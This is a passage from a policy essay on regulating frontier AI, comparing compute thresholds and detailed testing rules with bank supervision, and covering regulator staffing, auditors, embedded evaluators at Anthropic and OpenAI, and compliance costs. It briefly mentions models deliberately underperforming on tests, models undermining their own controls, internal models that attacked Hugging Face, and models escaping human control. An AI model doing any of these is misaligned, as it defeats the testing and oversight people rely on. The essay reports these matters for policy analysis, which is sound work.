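3. Is its wholesale funding, such as short-term borrowing from other institutions, below $177 billion? If so, clear it.
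4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it, and otherwise clear it.

The tree flags the Swiss bank UBS at once because its leverage ratio was 1.7% at the end of 2006, even though two of the other measures looked healthy. It clears the American bank Wachovia, which had large exposures to subprime mortgages that none of the questions covered.

A similar tree for AI could check in turn whether a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, whether its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and whether the model can complete a standard simulated cyberattack. The law would cover any model that met at least one of these conditions. The tree would still miss a start-up with a small model that was good only at biology, much as Wachovia was missed.

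### A measure that drifts away from the risk

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition that a simple measure still tracks the risk, and this is the weakest point in the argument for compute thresholds. The same amount of compute yields more capability each year, perhaps six times as much. By contrast, a bank that lends 100 can lose up to 100 on the loan, whether in 1990 or 2026. Bank exposures are not perfectly comparable, since accounting rules let American banks report smaller totals for derivatives than many foreign banks do, but adjusting for this barely changed Aikman and colleagues' results.

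This means that the bias of a fixed threshold grows while its variance stays at zero. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at exactly the right level today. Suppose also that testers can estimate how much compute it would have taken, at today's efficiency, to build an equally capable model. Their estimates are right on average but typically wrong by some factor in either direction. The threshold is then more accurate than the tests until the gain in efficiency exceeds the testers' typical error. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, that takes

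months = 12 × log(typical error) ÷ log(6).

The last column repeats the calculation for the lower estimate, a doubling every 16 months.

| Typical error of the tests | Threshold is more accurate for, at sixfold a year | At a doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 7 months | 2 years |
| A factor of 10 | 15 months | 4 years and 5 months |
| A factor of 100 | 2 years and 7 months | 8 years and 10 months |

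At the faster rate, a fixed threshold would become less accurate than even very poor tests within three years. A regulator that reset the threshold every year would keep the drift below a factor of six, and could then do better than tests with a typical error of a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that the threshold starts in the right place, which favors the threshold. It also leaves out the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms, which would push every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more tests would not correct the error.

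On this condition the evidence favours detailed rules over a fixed compute threshold, but it doesn't rule out other simple measures. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe 20 studies in which researchers predicted an outcome by counting the signs in its favour, giving each the same weight. On average this predicted better than regression, which estimates the best weight for each sign. Counting works well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are few cases relative to the number of signs, and the signs overlap.

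AI tests probably overlap heavily, since a single ability score can summarise 37 benchmarks. A rule covering any model that passes at least six of ten dangerous-capability tests might therefore work better than a formula with ten carefully chosen weights. It would also track capability more closely than compute does, although like any capability test it would come late and need frequent replacement. But it would miss a model that passed only the pathogen test, so passing any single test of a catastrophic ability should be enough to trigger duties.

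### The cost of each mistake

Simple rules make many mistakes even when they do better than detailed ones. At its best level, the leverage ratio caught 74% of the banks that later failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived. The four-question tree caught 82% of the failures but wrongly flagged 50% of the survivors. Compared with the ratio, the tree reduces missed failures by 8 percentage points and adds 15 points of false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a regulator gives missed failures about twice as much weight as false alarms.

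In AI, the harm done by a false alarm depends on what the rule requires. The condition that false alarms do little harm holds for a minimum standard that is inexpensive to meet, but it is doubtful for a cap, which could stop a harmless model altogether.

A missed danger is much harder to tolerate. A government can rescue a failing bank, as many did after 2007, but it can't reverse an epidemic. The leverage ratio missed 26% of failing banks, and a rule that missed the same share of dangerous models would be unacceptable as the only protection. The consequences of errors therefore favor using a simple rule to impose inexpensive duties, and weigh against using one to exempt every model below a threshold from further attention.

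### What repeated testing can show

Supporters of detailed rules can reply that the comparison with banks understates how much evidence AI regulators could have. A developer can copy a model and test it thousands of times before release, at little cost, whereas a supervisor can't put a bank through a thousand real crises to see how often it fails. If data are that easy to collect, AI is one of the problems where detailed methods do better.

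This reply works for abilities and for common behaviour. Testers who want to know how often a model breaks into a simulated network can repeat the exercise until they have a precise estimate. But the number of tests needed rises quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. If a model behaves safely in n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 1 in 1,000, so a service with 100 million requests a day could have up to 100,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

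Developers can automate tests on that scale, but it is harder to make the tests resemble the real danger. Attackers look for a request that works, so their attempts are not a random sample. Whether a model's answer leads to harm also depends on what a person can do with it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that last step directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

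Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The trial was imprecise because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would require between 600 and 700 participants. If only one novice in 1,000 could succeed unaided, detecting a doubling would require about 37,000. Measuring a harm directly therefore becomes less practical as the harm gets rarer.

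Looking at all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what an average novice could do, even though the leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

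But a regulator needs to know about the most dangerous users and the newest models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. A better trial of the same kind would be larger and slower, so its results would be even more out of date.

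If a law had required strong safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have shown whether the models met that threshold, and the law would have needed a fallback for inconclusive results. Aikman and colleagues found that a fallback of this kind can improve a detailed rule. When they added a floor to the model-based capital rule, set at half the long-run default rate, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest loans. The combined rule also generally required less capital than the fixed weights did. A floor under the test results could improve an AI rule in the same way, but a regulator would have to set it by judgement, whereas Aikman and colleagues could use 92 years of data on defaults.

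## How much supervision regulators can carry out

A fallback for inconclusive tests is useful only if someone can tell when a test is inconclusive. If a law requires developers to publish commitments and follow them, lawyers can do part of the supervision by comparing what a developer promised with what it later reported. Enforcing a compute threshold requires people who can audit a computing cluster. Detailed testing rules are the hardest for the state to supervise, because officials have to find the weak points in evaluations of cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control.

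### The regulators' powers and resources

The figures in the last column date from 2024 and 2025, and some have probably changed.

| Body | What it can do | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents and access to models; the Commission can impose fines and request recalls | More than 125 staff for all its work, including promoting the use of AI |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Test models that developers agree to share | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
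| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models under voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries; only the Attorney General can seek penalties | The state budget |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Receive disclosure statements and incident reports, and ask for more information | Charges to large frontier developers, from 2027 |

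AISI has the technical staff to do original testing, as its work on GPT-6 Astra showed, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model. The AI Office has that power, but its staff also handle the rest of the AI Act and several programmes unrelated to enforcement. The Office can bring in outside experts, and METR already gives it technical assistance. METR also works with AISI and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force, so several governments rely on the same small non-profit, which relies on AI companies for access to their models.

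California's arrangement depends heavily on the judgement of a few officials. Its Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. According to GovBuddy, SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't request a report to check whether the office understood it. The office has begun recruiting specialists, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

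Regulators supervise large banks far more closely. In June 2012 the head of the OCC told senators that about 65 of its examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase, where the Federal Reserve also had a team. The OCC team at this one bank was more than half the size of the AI Office's 2025 staff. Even so, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives that year, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept important information about those trades from the OCC. Having many examiners doesn't guarantee effective supervision, though a much smaller team probably wouldn't have done better.

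### An illustrative workload calculation

The number of full-time reviewers a regulator needs is roughly

reviewers = models × hours per review ÷ hours in a reviewer's year.

Suppose every model above the threshold needs one review a year and each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. A desk review might take 400 hours, enough for one specialist to spend two and a half weeks on each of the four risks in the EU Code of Practice. A deeper review might take about 1,100 hours, based on METR's recent study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. That study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

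The model counts come from Kumar and Manning, whose forecasts for 2028 are medians.

| Threshold | Models | Reviewers for desk reviews | Reviewers for deep reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, April 2025 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, April 2025 | 30 | 8 | 21 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2028 | 81 | 20 | 56 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, end of 2028 | 165 | 41 | 113 |
| A tenth of the largest run, new models each year | 15 | 4 | 10 |

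Deep reviews at the European threshold would need almost as many people in 2028 as the whole AI Office had in 2025. The forecast's 90% range is 71 to 210 reviewers. The relative threshold would need far fewer, partly because its row includes only new models.

These figures could be too high, since developers will have withdrawn many of the older models by 2028 and a regulator could review closely related models together. They could also be too low, because METR spent its 1,100 hours on one question about one company, whereas a full review of a model would cover several risks. The calculation also leaves out lawyers, managers and incident investigators.

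A regulator would need about 56 reviewers instead of 113 if it gave deep reviews to 33 of the 165 models and desk reviews to the other 132. It could also organise the work by company, as bank supervisors do. A resident team of six at each of ten frontier developers would take 60 people, fewer than the OCC had at JPMorgan, and the number would not rise each time a developer released another model. This is a practical argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-wide duties, whatever measure triggers them.

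### Why a blunt rule also needs skilled staff

Compute thresholds take far fewer staff to supervise than detailed technical rules. If two auditors spent a month at each of ten companies, the regulator would need only two full-time staff. But they would have to understand chip logs and training code well enough to notice a missing training run, and to decide whether compute used to generate synthetic data or train an abandoned model counted toward the total. The leverage ratio is easier to supervise because outside accountants already audit banks' balance sheets. No similar profession checks how AI companies use their chips.

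Supervising a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would take many more people. With Dean and Larsen's sample of about 30 projects per company every two weeks, auditors would check 7,800 projects a year at ten companies. If each check took four hours, they would need 31,200 hours a year, or about 20 full-time staff. Although the cap itself is simple, supervising it would take about half as many people as desk reviews of all 165 models.

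Publish-and-follow laws appear to need the fewest officials, partly because outsiders such as the Midas Project check whether companies keep some of their promises. But outsiders can't check promises about security or internal use, because the evidence is confidential. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe government verification as half of the bargain behind SB 53, so a state that can't verify what companies tell it mostly has to trust them.

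### Auditors that developers hire

From 2028, private auditors will do some of the supervision in Illinois through yearly audits, which gives the state more reviewers without hiring them. The auditors' fees can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Evidence from environmental auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.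 AI audits involve more judgement than pollution readings do, which would make leniency harder to detect.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A non-profit body would set standards and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, and the government would approve its rules. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies.

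The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An Illinois audit in 2028 may therefore catch mistakes and broken procedures but miss a determined attempt to mislead.

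Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions fail. This would be more useful than a certificate valid for a year, but somebody would have to monitor the company between audits.

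The supply of auditors also limits how much supervision regulators can carry out. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. That could train many people, but it would also make a large part of the new profession dependent on money from a company it evaluates.

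### A self-regulatory body under public supervision

In American securities markets, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an article published by Lawfare, proposes a similar body for frontier AI developers.

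The body could require every developer to let experts attack its model before release. Because the requirement would apply to all developers, none would lose customers to rivals that tested less carefully. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Developers' safety staff could serve on the committees that write audit rules. Industry would fund the body, which could then pay market wages instead of government salaries.

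That last point addresses a hiring problem, because AI companies can outbid almost any public employer for the people a regulator needs. The danger is that the companies would end up running their own regulator. The article argues that they already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that a formal body would at least give government and outsiders a defined role.

The difference in membership between FINRA and a frontier AI body weakens this reply. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker can easily control it, and expelling one hardly affects the market. A body for frontier AI might have ten members, and two or three could dominate it. Expelling one would remove a large share of the industry's customers and research from the body's supervision, unless the law also stopped that company from operating. The agency supervising the body would also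 need enough experts to recognise weak rules that members proposed, so the arrangement would save fewer public staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same month.

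Tests shortly before release come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also does not show whether monitors cover everywhere the company runs the model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

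Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. The company can require certain redactions, however, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

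This is a clear improvement on the previous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of a review of its August risk report or blocked the review's publication. It did neither, but readers had to rely on METR to tell them so.

OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave each a narrower task.

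- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their own controls. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot.
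- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which the table compares with those of METR at Anthropic and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
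| Redaction | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only internally |

The limit on internal models is the most damaging of these. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so under Transluce's terms the public might learn nothing about the next such case. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the terms don't provide for any regulator to see them.

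Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

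### What METR's access to Anthropic revealed

METR's work at Anthropic this autumn is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from inside a company. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

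Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders could not have learned this from the published report. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), questioned whether the company was still below its warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low.

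But readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, state which of them relied on redacted material, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

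Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help others do the same, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets. Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office already receives developers' safety frameworks unredacted, and it could receive evaluators' reports on the same terms.

The redactions also slow the development of better rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements that others can't inspect. METR's assessment supports this concern, because even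 people who saw the redacted evidence found several plausible interpretations of much of it. Other researchers might have helped decide between these interpretations, but they can't examine the evidence.

### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the people who supervise an industry come to serve its interests. It can happen without bribery, because an examiner who spends years inside a company may adopt its assumptions or hope to work there one day.

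In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR could never do the job of a bank supervisor. METR had about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

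Two months after Gyges wrote, METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic and told readers how much the company had removed, which is some evidence of its independence. METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyze data for the assessment. But we can't tell from one good report how METR would behave if a finding threatened a product launch, or if it expected to lose its access by publishing.

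Government examiners can also become too deferential to the banks they oversee, as David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, found when he reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009. Frontier AI has fewer experts than banking, and they move quickly between its institutions. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legal and often useful, and a legislature that banned them entirely would struggle to find anyone qualified.

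Bank examiners and embedded evaluators also have almost opposite powers. An examiner can demand documents and order changes, but US law keeps most findings secret. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, although it can publish its conclusions. A law could combine these powers by giving accredited evaluators a right of access, sending their unredacted reports to a regulator with enforcement powers, and letting them publish redacted versions. A company would then break the law by removing an evaluator, which is now a business decision. The regulator would still need enough skilled staff to understand the reports and act on them.

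## What compliance costs and how smaller developers are exempted

To comply with detailed rules, developers need the same scarce specialists as their regulators. They have to design tests for cyberattack and pathogen risks, write a safety framework, secure the model weights and answer officials' questions. Much of this work takes about as long at a company with a hundred customers as at one with a hundred million, so its cost is largely fixed and takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

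### How a fixed cost falls on different firms

Suppose a compliance programme costs $5 million a year, with $3 million for 12 specialists, $1 million for outside evaluators and $1 million for security and the compute used in tests.

| Annual revenue | Cost of the programme as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% |

The largest company would probably spend more because it has more models to test. But if it spent ten times as much, the programme would take only 0.25% of its revenue, a hundredth of the smallest firm's share. A simple duty costs much less. If an engineer needed two weeks to calculate and report a model's training compute, at a cost of $10,000, even the smallest firm would spend only 0.05% of its revenue.

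Measuring compliance costs against revenue can exaggerate the burden on an AI start-up funded mainly by investors. At the chip prices in the earlier examples, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million, and the programme would add less than 4% to that cost. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and the programme would add 36%. A high compute threshold therefore already acts as a kind of size exemption, because it excludes models that cost less to train.

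Some safeguards cost more as a company grows. OpenAI's new monitoring increases its compute use by about 20%. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on compute would pay $200 million for monitoring, and one that spends $10 million would pay $2 million. A rule requiring such monitoring could cost far more in total than paperwork requirements, but it would not put small firms at the same disadvantage.

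### What the published estimates measure

The best-known estimates of what it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act concern ordinary uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission published its own estimates when it proposed the act in April 2021, relying on a study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies that estimated how long each duty would take and what that time would cost. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission was defending its own proposal, so it had a reason to prefer low figures.

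Three months later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to produce a much more alarming estimate, a cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk system to market. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The study had estimated that cost at €193,000 to €330,000.

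CEPS researchers replied that the €31 billion figure was exaggerated. Their highest cost estimate applied only to companies that had none of the required procedures, and only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small share of all AI. The reply is convincing about the total but less so about small firms, because a small firm that starts with no procedures has to pay for them and has fewer products over which to spread the cost.

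None of these figures measures the cost of regulating frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The €31 billion figure, for example, is not an estimate of what a compute threshold would cost.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several AI models to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000. The wide range shows how rough the method is, and staff hours leave out most of the cost of stronger security or monitoring. New York has also rewritten the act since then. Still, the estimate is surprisingly low for one from a sceptic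 of regulation.

The evidence on California's SB 53 is a statement by Anthropic, which the act covers. When it endorsed the bill in 2025, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the act added little to those companies' costs. But a newcomer would have to build these practices from nothing, and Anthropic would benefit from a rule that cost its future rivals more than itself. These estimates are too rough to weigh against the benefits of a frontier law, but they suggest that paperwork is a small expense for any company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

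### Exemptions in the state laws and the EU

California, New York and Illinois deal with the problem mainly through a $500 million revenue threshold. A frontier developer below it has only the basic duties, which carry no fines. In the example, the programme costs a company at the threshold 1% of its revenue, which it can probably bear.

Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, defended a $500 million revenue threshold in an interview with WIRED, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". But Anysphere, a start-up founded in 2022 and known for the programming tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A stronger defence is that a start-up of that size can afford the compliance programme, which would cost 0.5% of its revenue.

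The EU gives small firms lighter duties instead of an exemption. It defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. For high-risk systems, these firms can use simpler technical documentation, pay lower fees for official checks and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending some of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million.

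Small developers of general-purpose models get less relief. The act's recitals call for simplified ways for smaller companies to comply, but a start-up whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP still has the systemic-risk duties. It can also face a higher maximum fine than a small firm selling a high-risk system. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a small firm's maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which is €600,000 for a firm with a turnover of €20 million. For general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the two, so the same firm could be fined €15 million, three quarters of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far, but a cautious investor might still worry.

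The EU's definition can also favour a well-funded company. A laboratory with 200 staff, billions of euros from investors and almost no sales could count as a small enterprise because it has to meet only one of the two financial limits. It would lose that status if a large company owned enough of it.

### Tiers by size in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered several ways to combine these tests. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also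 included a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, unlike the state laws. A start-up below that threshold would have been exempt from even the basic duties, however large its model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill takes up the frontier-safety part of that draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the largest of them would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess their safety work continuously.

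The tiers therefore spare middle-sized developers the cost of an auditor but not the cost of writing a plan. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. He also said it ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research, which would cover a laboratory with rich investors and few customers.

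The sponsors also argue that one national standard would save companies from complying with differing state laws. This saving is probably modest for now, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and one safety framework can therefore serve for all of them. The main differences a developer has to handle are the reporting deadlines, New York's disclosure statement and the Illinois audit. The saving would grow if more states passed laws that differed from these.

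### The draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft drew criticism from opposite directions.

One critic, the venture capitalist and former Trump adviser David Sacks, predicted that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In the post, reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he concedes that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". According to EconoTimes, he added six weeks later that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms. This is the fixed-cost argument, but he gave no figures. Sacks's firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in keeping their costs down.

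Whether the prediction is right depends on a second condition, a developer's AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic (2026) published the policy behind the draft in June as its Advanced AI Framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Under the framework, a developer has duties only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both conditions.

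If the bill keeps the financial test, a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run and earns $20 million a year would have no duties under it, and the bill would cover far fewer models than the 165 forecast to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Without that test, Sacks would be largely right. Even with it, the word "eventually" is partly justified. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, but AI companies' sales are growing much faster than prices, so each year more of them will pass the $500 million threshold. They would be able to afford the programme by then, which weakens the complaint about cost but not the complaint that the law would reach well beyond the frontier.

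Cimino's public reply answers four criticisms, most of them from people who thought the bill too weak, but does not address the compute threshold. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves.

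The lack of licensing for auditors also affects cost. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that without it, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Compliance would then be cheap for every company, large or small, but worth very little. Anthropic's framework had warned in June about companies shopping for lenient evaluators, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

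*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the wording in its draft bill on which state laws the bill would override. Cimino also thought it was probably time to reconsider how much harm a model must threaten before the government can block it, a level the draft copied from California law.

### Bunching and merging at a size threshold

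A sharp size threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it or jump well past it. For years, New York Community Bank kept its assets just under $50 billion, the threshold for stricter supervision under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis. In 2015 it agreed to buy a smaller bank, Astoria Financial, which would have taken it far enough past the threshold to spread the cost of that supervision over a larger business. The two banks abandoned the deal at the end of 2016. The accounting researchers Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found that other banks just below Dodd-Frank's thresholds also became more likely to make acquisitions.

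AI developers have less reason to limit their growth. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, and the $5 million programme begins at $500 million. The company is worse off just above the threshold, but an extra $25 million of revenue pays for the programme. A company whose revenue doubles every year would add that much to its annual revenue in less than a month, so it would make little sense to turn customers away to avoid the programme.

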